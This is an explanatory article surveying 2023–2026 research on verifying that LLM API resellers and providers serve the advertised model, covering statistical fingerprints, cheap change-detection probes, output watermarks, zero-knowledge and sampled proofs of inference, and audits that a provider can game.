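Language models are bad at choosing at random. When asked for a random number, they favour certain numbers, and the favourites differ from model to model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, an October paper, use these habits to check resellers:

1. The auditor writes five questions with a fixed set of answers, such as letters, numbers or colours.
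2. It puts each question to the official endpoint 1,000 times and counts the answers, including those that break the required format. These counts are the model's fingerprint, which the auditor stores.
3. It puts each question to the reseller 50 times, which makes 250 requests.
4. For each question, it calculates how likely a difference as large as the observed one would be if both endpoints had the same preferences. This probability is the p-value.
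5. It combines the five p-values into one and flags the reseller if the result is 0.05 or less.

Suppose the official endpoint answers "7" in 300 of 1,000 cases and the reseller does so in 30 of 50. If both answered "7" at the same rate, the best estimate of that rate would be 330 out of 1,050, so the auditor would expect about 16 sevens from the reseller. For each of the four counts (sevens and other answers from each source), the auditor squares the difference between the observed and expected numbers and divides by the expected number. The results add up to 19.9, and chance alone would produce a total that large less than once in 100,000 audits.

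Some questions may not distinguish the two models at all, so the combined value has to preserve strong evidence from a single question. The auditor calculates

T = the average of tan(π(½ − pⱼ)), and then p = ½ − arctan(T)/π.

If one question gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined value is 0.005, whereas their plain average would be 0.4. However, the published algorithm mishandles questions to which both endpoints always give the same answer. It sets the p-value for such a question to 1, which makes the tangent so negative that it cancels all the other evidence, so an auditor should leave these questions out.

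Miao and colleagues had each of 16 models pose as each of the others, which gave 240 substitutions. Even in the hardest case, the combined p-value averaged about 0.005. For the four models they priced, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents, and a stored fingerprint cost at most 96 cents. The audit made the right decision for these four more than 99.5% of the time. That figure is a poor measure of false alarms, because honest service was only one of the 16 cases it covered. A test that caught every substitute but flagged 5% of honest resellers would still be right 99.7% of the time.

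The fingerprints can also help the auditor identify the substitute model and estimate the substitution rate. In simulations where half of the requests went to another model, the typical error in the estimated rate was about six percentage points with 50 answers per question and less than two with 500.

### A different model or different settings

A failed audit doesn't show why the answers differ. When Miao and colleagues kept the genuine DeepSeek model but added an instruction to answer directly or in lower case, it failed the audit at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less affected, passing at least 69% of the time under each minor change they tried.

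IRIS, the July 2026 audit in which Zhang and colleagues look for tells, is meant to react to a change of model but not of temperature. It asks for random digits or strings and describes each reply by 179 features, such as how often each symbol occurs. A classifier trained on replies from the official endpoint and from possible substitutes then estimates the probability that the official model wrote the reply. If that probability is low enough, the reply counts as a tell. Let f be the share of tells among the reseller's replies, a the share for the official model and t the share for the substitute. The estimated substitution rate is

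(f − a) / (t − a).

With a = 1%, t = 51% and f = 16%, for example, the estimate is 30%.

IRIS estimated a substitution rate of 0.04 when only the temperature changed, compared with 0.53 when the model changed. The two cases are easy to tell apart, although 0.53 would be much too low if the swap was complete. Changing the temperature makes the model's most likely outputs more or less likely, while changing the model alters which outputs are likely.

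In tests on 17 commercial models, 80 requests were enough to detect a 30% substitution rate 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. This average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models because their replies were too similar. Many of the excluded pairs were closely related models, which is worrying because a developer's cheaper model is an obvious substitute for its more expensive one.

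Temperature is also only one of many settings. IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs of hosts running the same open-weight model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to differences in precision and serving software. They don't try to detect lower reasoning effort, so a subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee would need a different test.

#### Using tool choices instead of text

Hidden instructions from a reseller can change the wording of every answer, so *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) instead examines which tools a model chooses. In each task, the auditor offers the model several tools that do the same job. For example, the model may be asked to schedule a meeting using one of several calendar programs from different companies. The tool descriptions are equally long and their order is random, so neither length nor order should influence the choice. The auditor repeats each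 of 20 such tasks 50 times and calculates how often each tool was chosen at each of the two endpoints, as a share of all choices. The auditor then adds up the squared differences between the endpoints' shares and judges the total by shuffling, as in the two-sample test. The 1,000 requests usually cost well under a dollar.

The tool audit, the two-sample test and the rank test each distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open-weight models. Their false-alarm rates differed when Wang and colleagues kept the model the same but added instructions of three lengths, the shortest being a single space. In 15 tests across five models, the tool audit raised one false alarm (7%), the rank test eight and the two-sample test ten. With so few tests, the tool audit's true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 32%, but the audit still looks clearly better than the other two.

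They also found that an auditor can notice hidden instructions by counting the tokens in its own request and comparing that with the number the service reports processing. In a scan of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, 44% deviated from the model's official format, and some of these had added instructions.

For closed models, the official endpoint replaces the local copy. The audit distinguished the two models in each of the 36 possible pairs of nine OpenAI models, and all nine passed when Wang and colleagues bought access to them through OpenRouter.

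Partial substitution is a serious weakness of the audit. When GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-4o on 60% of requests, the audit detected it, but at 50% it did not. With the newer GPT-5.4 and its mini version, it missed even 60%. Wang and colleagues argue that having to run the genuine model so often limits what a dishonest reseller can gain. But a reseller that substitutes half of the requests still keeps half of the possible saving, which may be enough to make cheating worthwhile.

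Imitating another model's tool choices was harder. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to copy a larger one on 48 tasks. The small model passed the audit on those tasks but failed on 12 new ones, so an auditor should keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly. The random-choice questions are harder to keep secret because the auditor has to repeat each one 50 times.

### A watermark in the reasoning summary

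If the provider cooperates, an auditor can have a recognisable mark built into the model's output. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (October 2026), Zhang, Sun and colleagues put the mark in the reasoning summary, a short account of the model's working that some services show next to the answer. This leaves the answer almost unaffected.

The auditor gives each model its own secret list of words, about 30% of the vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries. To check a summary, the auditor counts the listed words and compares the total with the usual count for the claimed model. The auditor can apply this test to a single response instead of collecting hundreds of answers for a fingerprint.

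With a 1% false-alarm rate, the check detected 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming. The main tests used four small open-weight models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, so it isn't clear how well the mark would work in a leading closed model. Deleting words or reordering sentences made almost no difference to detection. Translating the summaries into another language and back reduced detection to 79% on average. A substitute trained to imitate marked summaries passed the check up to 63% of the time.

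A dishonest provider could have a cheap model answer the client's question and the agreed model write a short summary of the result. Even a perfect mark would then show only which model wrote the summary.

### How common substitution is among resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that often serve countries where the model developers don't sell access. The study found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four services have since closed.

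The researchers chose three popular services and tested eight models on each with LLMmap, a program that asks a set of prepared questions and finds the most similar model in a library. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised. The result is often quoted as a rate of fraud, but the 11 cases vary a lot:

| What the endpoint most resembled | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
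| A small open-weight model | 4 | GLM-4-9B sold as GPT-5 |
| The same developer's model without its reasoning mode | 2 | DeepSeek-Chat sold as DeepSeek-Reasoner |
| Another version of the same model | 1 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 sold as DeepSeek-Chat |
| A larger or newer model from the same developer | 4 | GPT-5 sold as GPT-5 mini |

A reseller probably wouldn't save money by replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5, so the last four cases may be fingerprinting errors, or the requests may have been routed that way for other reasons. LLMmap can also only identify models in its library. The two endpoints sold as GPT-5 were much further from their closest match, GLM-4-9B, than the official GPT-5 endpoint was from its own entry, so the real substitute may have been a model the library didn't contain.

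Random errors can't explain all 11 failures. In a controlled test with known models, LLMmap had a 3% false-positive rate on honest endpoints. At that rate, the expected number of false positives among 24 honest endpoints would be less than one. But the test covered only three honest endpoints, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues don't extend their results to the 14 services they didn't test. Wu and colleagues also found that problems were common when they bought from 20 resellers, though they measured accuracy rather than model identity.

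Fingerprint checks and accuracy tests can disagree. All three services passed the fingerprint check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet they scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% for the official endpoint. Their scores were almost the same, which suggests a common supplier or setting, but the researchers couldn't establish the cause. Conversely, one service apparently sold a small Qwen model as GPT-4o mini, and it scored 43% on a set of difficult science questions, too close to the genuine model's 45% for a client to notice the substitution from that test alone. On competition mathematics, it scored only 3%, compared with 14% for the genuine model.

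### When the official endpoint changes

All these comparisons depend on the official endpoint still running the agreed model. If the developer secretly switches to a cheaper version, an honest reseller passes the change on, so the two endpoints still match and the comparison doesn't detect the switch.

A stored fingerprint creates the opposite problem, a false alarm. If an auditor fingerprints the official endpoint in June and the developer updates the model in July, an honest reseller will fail an audit in August. Recording a new fingerprint before every audit would prevent this, but it would also hide the developer's change. The auditor therefore needs to keep the old fingerprints of the official endpoint and compare new ones with them.

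In a widely discussed early comparison of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and told them to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The comparison showed how much a model could change under the same name, though this was not a hidden substitution, since OpenAI openly offered both versions under separate dates.

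Critics objected that changed behaviour need not mean lower ability, and the paper's results support them. Answers averaged 638 characters in the March version and about four in the June version, which did not follow the instruction and gave only a verdict. The June version called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, and because half of them were prime, this alone produced a score close to 50%. Without the instruction, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%, about a quarter of the original drop. Over the same period, GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the same questions.

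This objection matters less for deployment verification than for judging quality. A client whose software depended on the written steps had a problem even if the June version could still have produced them. But the client couldn't have concluded from the scores that OpenAI was saving money with a weaker model.

### Cheap repeated probes

Chen and colleagues used long sets of questions, which would be expensive to repeat every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reduces the test to a one-letter prompt. The client sends "x", asks for a single token in reply, and records the logarithms of the probabilities that the service reports for the most likely tokens. Almost any change to the weights shifts these numbers slightly.

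The numbers also fluctuate when nothing has changed, because they depend on the hardware and on the other requests that the server is processing. The client therefore averages several probes before comparing two periods. For n tokens with average log probabilities aᵢ before and bᵢ now, the distance is

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n.

If two tokens move from −0.5 and −2.0 to −0.7 and −1.6, for example, S is 0.3. The alarm threshold again comes from shuffling.

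A year of hourly probes costs 14 cents at the prices of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, in which the researchers slightly adjusted a model's weights using one example conversation.

Only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints that responded reported token probabilities. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only text. It involves finding "border inputs", short prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the more likely token, but when there is a tie, tiny calculation differences determine which one it returns, so the reply varies. Even a small change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model returns the same token every time.

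To find these prompts, the client sends many short inputs three times each and keeps those whose replies differ. It records 50 replies to each of five such prompts and later collects three more replies to each. If a prompt is still evenly tied, its three replies will all match a quarter of the time. The probability of this happening by chance for all five prompts is about one in a thousand.

The table compares methods on small open-weight models that the researchers changed by different amounts. The last column gives the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result for border inputs comes from a later test with more models.

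| Method | Needs | Hourly checks for a year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Reported probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | Text | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| 100 algebra questions | Text | $332 | 0.88 |
| Two-sample test | Text | $146 | 0.67 |

Both cheap methods found changes on commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues tracked the token probabilities of 189 endpoints, some of them for four months or more, and found 37 suspected changes, all but three in open-weight models. They flagged a change only when S was far above its usual level, so they would have missed a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

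Chauvin and colleagues used border inputs to test 53 endpoints over 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI had announced one of these changes in its public changelog, where it said that requests for an older Mistral model would now go to a different model. The researchers had no such confirmation for most of the others.

A client that repeats these probes for months needs an alarm rule that stays valid under constant checking, such as one based on an e-process. It should also expect providers to make some probes more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter. That would raise the cost of hourly probing to only about $1.70 a year.

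### Changes nobody intended

Comparing a model's current token probabilities with earlier ones can show that something changed, but not why. New weights, lower precision, different graphics processors and an added instruction can all shift these probabilities. Occasionally the pattern of changes suggests the cause. On one endpoint, the names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, so the likely cause was a harmless change in how the service converted tokens into text.

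A provider's model can change without any intent to cheat, as happened with the faults that Anthropic described in September 2025. Chauvin and colleagues note that these went undetected for weeks. In three incidents that year, users of the social network X got a version of xAI's Grok with altered instructions. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a faulty update.

Hourly probes might have missed the beginning of Anthropic's routing error. At the initial rate of 0.8%, a probe would have reached a wrong server about once every five days, and averaging results over a day would have hidden most of the effect. Comparing a reseller with Anthropic's own service would not have helped, because the same fault could have affected both.

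Monitoring a reseller and the official endpoint together can help a client narrow down the cause of a change. The developer is probably responsible if both change on the same day, but probably not if only the reseller changes. If the reseller has been selling a substitute since the first day, its record will look stable, and only the comparison with the official endpoint can reveal the substitution.

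### What the probes reveal about the model

Chauvin and colleagues cite studies that used token probabilities to recover hidden prompts and to work out a commercial model's internal width and the weights of its final layer. Text alone can reveal trade secrets too. Zhang and colleagues' IRIS paper cites work that estimates how many weights a model has from how many obscure facts it can state correctly, and other work that finds the end of its training data by asking about recent events. Token counts can reveal the approximate length of a provider's hidden instructions. Tool choices can show what a model was built from, which a company selling a lightly modified version of someone else's model may not want its clients to find out. Wang and colleagues tested three Hermes models, each trained from a different base model, and found that each one's tool choices were closer to those of its own base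 than to those of the other Hermes models.

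## Proving that a secret model produced the answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that a particular set of weights produced a single answer, without revealing the weights. Fingerprints and probes need many answers, and even then they only show which model probably produced them.

In 2017, before today's language models, Ghodsi, Gu and Garg published SafetyNets, a method for checking the work of neural networks run on an untrusted cloud. The main difficulty is that the proof has to cover every calculation, and one pass through GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, takes more than 100 million multiplications. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) makes the task more manageable by proving each layer of the model separately.

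### How the layer proofs fit together

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them with its own weights and passes on a new list. NanoZK works as follows:

1. Before the service starts, the provider publishes a commitment to the weights. This is the root of a Merkle tree, as in the 2022 storage protocol, and is only 32 bytes long.
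2. For each request, the provider runs the model and makes a commitment to every list that passes from one layer to the next.
3. For each layer, the provider proves that the committed weights turn the list before that layer into the list after it. Two more proofs cover the steps from the request to the first list and from the last list to the answer.
4. The provider sends the client the answer, the commitments and the proofs.

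Neighbouring proofs share a commitment. The list that leaves layer 5 also enters layer 6, so its commitment appears in both proofs. If the list contains the numbers h₁ to hₙ, the commitment is

B = h₁G₁ + … + hₙGₙ + rU,

where the Gs and U are fixed public points on an elliptic curve and r is a random number that hides the list. A provider that wanted to end layer 5 with one list and start layer 6 with another would need two lists with the same B. To find them, it would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem, for which there is no known practical method on curves of this size, although a large quantum computer could do it. The provider also hashes the commitments in order, each together with the previous hash, so changing one commitment would change every later hash.

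The client first compares the commitment to the weights with the one published for the agreed model. It then recalculates the chain of hashes and checks every layer's proof. Finally, it checks that the first proof starts from its own request and that the last commitment matches the answer it received. The provider therefore can't reuse an answer it stored from a different request.

To prove a single layer, the provider writes all the intermediate numbers into a large table whose rows must satisfy fixed equations, such as a × b = c. Checking every row would take the client as long as doing the calculation itself, so the provider turns each column into a polynomial and commits to it, and the client checks the equations at a random point, called the challenge. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so this check almost always catches even one wrong row. The provider calculates the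 challenge by hashing its commitments, so it can't choose a convenient one and doesn't have to wait for the client.

Exponentials and similar functions don't fit into such equations, so NanoZK approximates them with tables of precomputed values. This barely changed how well the tested models predicted text. But the proof applies to a version of the model that uses these tables and 16-bit numbers, and an ordinary service rounds differently. The provider has to compute the answer with the same arithmetic as the proof, or the two may not match. NanoZK also assumes that the model always picks the most likely next word, so there are no random numbers to fix in advance.

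### What a valid proof guarantees

A proof system is sound if a provider has almost no chance of getting a false statement accepted. To cheat in NanoZK, the provider would need a valid proof of a false statement about some layer, two lists with the same commitment, or two inputs with the same hash. Wang puts the probability of each at no more than 2⁻¹²⁸ per proof. A model with L layers needs L + 2 proofs, so the total error is at most

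3 × (L + 2) × 2⁻¹²⁸.

For 32 layers this is about 3 × 10⁻³⁷. One of the paper's tables gives the error of a full check as below 10⁻³⁷, but the formula gives an error that low only for models with up to nine layers. The difference hardly matters, because a software bug is far more likely than an error at either rate. The bound also holds for a malicious provider, since it doesn't depend on what the provider stands to gain.

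A proof is zero-knowledge if the client learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. Cryptographers show this by describing a simulator, a program that is given only the commitment, the request and the answer but can produce a convincing imitation of the proof. The client can learn no more from the real proof than from the imitation, which contains no information about the weights. The simulator succeeds only because it can choose the random challenges itself, which a real provider can't do.

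The client still learns the number of layers, which it can count from the number of proofs, and the size of each layer, which it needs to check the proofs. The provider can read every request, because NanoZK doesn't hide the client's data from it.

### Minutes for a small model

Wang measured most of the timings on a server processor without a GPU. Each layer has two halves: attention, which relates the tokens of a text to each other, and the MLP, which processes each token's numbers separately. The width is how many numbers the model keeps for each token.

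| Width | Proving the attention half | Checking it | Proving the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.9 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 64 | 22 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 128 | 93 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 94 seconds |
| 256 | 184 seconds | 3.4 seconds | Not enough memory |
| 768 (projected, with a GPU) | 25 seconds | – | 68 seconds |

The MLP half took about 6.3 seconds to prove at every width from 64 to 768, even though its number of multiplications also grows with the square of the width. Wang explains that the proof's table has a fixed size and that narrower models leave rows empty, but treats the exact layout as an implementation detail.

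The last row is for the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million weights. At 68 seconds per layer, a complete proof would take about 14 minutes, or two minutes with 12 GPUs in parallel. Even these times seem optimistic. If the measured growth continued to width 768, the attention half alone would take about 28 minutes on the processor. A 30-fold speed-up, the highest Wang assumes, would reduce this to 55 seconds, not 25. In Wang's test of the most demanding calculation, a GPU was at best about twice as fast as a 32-thread processor.

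The proofs for all 12 layers total only 83 kilobytes, but they take a long time to check. Wang projects about six minutes for GPT-2 on a single processor thread, although an ordinary computer can run GPT-2 itself in seconds. An appendix gives much shorter checking times, for example 25 milliseconds instead of 3.4 seconds at width 256. The appendix used a processor about twice as fast, which can't explain the difference.

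Other systems are faster than NanoZK. In Wang's comparison, zkLLM, a 2024 system, proved a GPT-2 answer in 15.8 seconds on a data-centre GPU, and zkGPT took 21.8 seconds without one. NanoZK's advantage is that the client can store and recheck each layer's proof separately.

Recent systems can handle much larger models. *Sable* (2026) compares proving times per weight and token. On a model with 13 billion weights, zkLLM took 30.2 picoseconds, or about six and a half minutes for a text of 1,000 tokens. Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds on a model with 32 billion weights, or 15 to 24 seconds for 1,000 tokens. Part of the improvement comes from newer hardware, and Sable doesn't hide the weights. FlashProve, which Anthropic introduced in November in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), does hide them and takes 0.56 picoseconds, counting only the weights that the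 model uses for each token. It is meant to address several problems, including routing services that secretly substitute another model to save money.

These times are still too long for a conversation in which every answer has to wait for its proof. The proofs also add overhead, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts at 70 to 95 times.

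The provider could instead answer immediately and prove a random sample of 460 answers at the end of each month, as in the adapted storage protocol. For a client with a million similar requests a month, proving 460 of them with FlashProve would add only 3 to 4% to the total computing cost. A client with 10,000 requests would need the same 460 proofs, which would make the service four or five times as expensive.

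To prove an answer afterwards, the provider must be able to reproduce the calculation exactly, which is difficult if the proof and the ordinary service use different arithmetic. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs that work with an ordinary service, including its usual rounding and random choice of words. They are meant to let the client verify the model, precision, hidden instructions and reasoning effort without revealing the instructions or the reasoning. Song's program checks an 8-megabyte proof in about 10 milliseconds. Because the system only spot-checks the calculation, its error bounds are higher than NanoZK's. They are about one in a trillion or one in a million, depending on the mode.

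### Checking four layers out of 32

A NanoZK client can save time by checking the proofs of only a few layers. If it picks k of the L layers at random and the provider has tampered with one of them, the client catches this with probability k/L. If it makes a new random choice for each of r answers, the probability of catching the provider at least once is

1 − (1 − k/L)^r.

The table shows the result for a client that checks four of 32 layers.

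| Answers checked | One layer wrong in every answer | One layer wrong in one answer out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 74% | 6% |
| 23 | 95% | 13% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 47% |
| 478 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

A profit-seeking provider would save only about 3% of its computing by skipping one layer out of 32. If it skipped half of them, the client would have a 95% chance of catching it on the first answer. A malicious provider may need to change only one step, and changing the last would let it insert any answer it liked. Wang's selection procedure never picks the first and last steps, which lie outside the L layers, so a careful client should always check those two as well.

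The client must pick the layers after the provider has published its commitments. Otherwise the provider knows which layers it can safely tamper with. If the provider also waits for this choice before making any proofs, it has to prove four layers instead of 32.

Wang suggests concentrating checks on the layers that most affect the output. In GPT-2, the most influential half of the layers accounted for 65% of the total influence, compared with 54% for a random half. But if a client always checks the same layers, the provider can tamper with the others.

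### Cheaper checks and who needs the weights

Several schemes avoid full proofs by checking only samples of the calculation. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to the lists of numbers that pass between layers. The client picks some entries, and the provider reveals them along with the numbers used to calculate them. The client recalculates the entries from those numbers and the model's weights.

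In a test with a 13-billion-weight model, the method added 0.97% to the provider's computing time. The client's check took another 0.12% of the time needed to run the model. The same team measured 803 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The client doesn't need a GPU but has to know the weights, so the method suits open models, or closed models whose weights the client holds under a confidentiality agreement.

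The scheme detected 96% of the attacks in the main test and 90% of switches to 4-bit weights in another test. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme doesn't prove that the whole answer is correct. It can miss an error in a layer the client didn't pick, or one small enough to look like rounding. The parties also have to trust whoever set up the public parameters.

They also tested a provider that knew how the client picked layers. When the client always picked the most influential layers, the provider could tamper with the rest every time without detection, but this changed the answer in only 4% of cases. When the client picked at random, 20% of the attacks went undetected, and 11% both went undetected and changed the answer. A client mainly concerned about wrong answers might therefore prefer to pick the most influential layers, but random selection is much better for ensuring that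 the provider does all the work it was paid for.

#### Following a path through the model

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the client holds a commitment to the weights instead of a copy. The provider makes a second commitment, to the value of every node in the network during the calculation. The client picks a random node in the last layer, and the provider reveals its value, the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them. The client checks the calculation, then randomly picks one of the nodes that feed into that node and repeats the process back to the input.

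In their experiments, checking isolated nodes worked less well than checking complete paths. Related models behave almost identically in the early layers, so a random check there often passes even if the final answer is wrong. A complete path always includes the later layers, where the differences are larger, and ends at the client's own input, which the provider can't alter. Every path they tested distinguished the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 from its chat version.

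The formal guarantee covers only a provider that runs a different model, gets clearly different answers and commits to that model's real values. The researchers also tried to forge values that would fit the agreed model, and every attempt failed on the language model. However, a malicious provider could concentrate its tampering in a single node. In a layer with 4,096 nodes, one random path would have at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding that node. It is also unclear how well the scheme works for quantized models, where a provider might hide its changes among the rounding errors. Anchuri and colleagues recommend the scheme for services that handle many requests or face heavy penalties, so that even a low detection rate deters cheating.

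The scheme also leaks weights, because the provider reveals some of them at every check. Weights make up half of the 3.4-megabyte proof, and the whole model is about 14 gigabytes, so a client could collect a large part of the model over several thousand checks. The researchers suggest a zero-knowledge proof for the path alone, which should still be much faster than one for the whole model.

They also describe a protocol for a client that can pay two providers, at least one of which is honest. If the two answers differ, the providers repeatedly halve the calculation until they find the first step on which they disagree. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the model's size, so even a very large model needs few rounds.

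#### A trained detector

SVIP, from 2024, trains a small program to recognise the agreed model's internal activity. Anchuri and colleagues point out that SVIP needs new training for each model and a trusted intermediary to give clients secret values. The intermediary has to replace these secrets regularly because a provider could pose as a client and try to work them out.

The table gives the measured overhead. The first three rows come from Baser and colleagues and the last two from Anchuri and colleagues, who used different hardware.

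| Scheme | Weights in the model | What the client needs | Provider's extra time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | A commitment | 803 seconds | 4 seconds |
| TensorCommitments | 13 billion | The weights | 99 milliseconds | 12 milliseconds |
| SVIP | 13 billion | A trained detector and a secret | 1.7 milliseconds | 5.6 milliseconds |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | A commitment | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
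| Path checks | 7 billion | A commitment | 5.8 milliseconds | 12 milliseconds |

#### Sharing the calculation with the client

The client can also take part in the calculation. In *Maverick* (2026), it hands the provider the multiplications by large tables of weights, which make up most of the computation, and checks the results. A classic method shows why checking can take much less computation than multiplying. Suppose a table W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). For the input (5, 6), the provider should return (17, 39). Beforehand, the client picks two secret random numbers, say 2 and 1, multiplies the first row by 2 and the second by 1, and adds them to get (5, 8). It can then check any result by comparing two short sums. Here, the input gives 5 × 5 + 8 × 6 = 73, and the provider's result gives 2 × 17 + 1 × 39 = 73. If the random numbers came from a large range, a wrong result would almost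 always give a different total.

Maverick uses a newer method that also relies on preparation in advance. It is fast enough for conversation. In tests with Llama 4, a model with 400 billion weights, a laptop received 7 to 15 tokens per second and a desktop computer with a GPU received 24 to 33. A slower mode also hides the client's input from the provider. However, somebody has to prepare the checks from the model's weights. This is easy for the open models in these tests, but with a secret model the client would need the owner's help.

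### From the commitment to the model's name

A proof shows that the committed weights produced the answer, but not that they belong to the model the client has paid for. A provider could commit to a small model, sell it under the name of a large one, and give a valid proof for every answer. Wang lists this among the things NanoZK can't prevent and suggests a trusted public registry that links model names to commitments.

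Clients of an open model don't need one, because they can calculate the commitment themselves, just as they can calculate the hash in an attestation report. To do so, they need the rules for ordering and rounding the weights to be public.

A reseller of a closed model doesn't have the weights, so it would have to get each proof from the model's maker and pass it on. If the maker has published its commitment to the weights, the client can use the proof to check both the model and the request. If the reseller secretly added its own instructions, the proof would not match the request the client sent.

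If the client buys directly from the maker, the commitment shows only whether the weights have changed, as a published hash does with attestation. The maker should put the commitment in a public record that nobody can alter, like Apple's log of its server software. Otherwise, the maker could give different clients different commitments under the same model name.

### A model that does well only in its audit

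A client may not know what a commitment stands for. An auditor could help by testing the committed model's accuracy, and the provider can prove the result without revealing the weights. However, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correct proof of this kind can be very misleading.

An insurer, for example, might use a secret model to decide claims. An auditor chooses a set of test cases, and the insurer proves that its model gets enough of them right. Later, the insurer proves to each customer that the same model decided their claim. All these proofs can be valid even if the model decides most real claims wrongly.

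The audit can be manipulated if the insurer sees the test cases before it commits to a model, because it can then design training data that produces good results on those cases and bad ones elsewhere. It doesn't have to break any cryptography or cheat during training. In one experiment, the resulting model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new data of the same kind. A standard statistical comparison of the training and audit data didn't reveal the manipulation. Luck and colleagues examined nine published audit schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, in some cases because they used public test data.

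The remedy is for the provider to commit to a model first and for the auditor to draw the test cases afterwards, independently of the model and its training data. Even ten fresh cases would expose the model in the experiment, since its chance of getting all ten right would be less than 1 in 170,000. Every new audit needs new data because the auditor can't reuse cases the provider has already seen.

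In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the provider commits to the model, the auditor then selects the test texts, and the provider proves the score. For a model with 13 billion weights, producing the proof took 131 seconds and checking it took less than half a second. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) proposes generating the test cases from a public random value, such as a lottery draw, that nobody knows until the model is fixed, so the auditor couldn't leak them in advance, even deliberately. But cases generated this way are artificial, and a good score on them is of little use to an insurance company unless they resemble the claims letters it sends.
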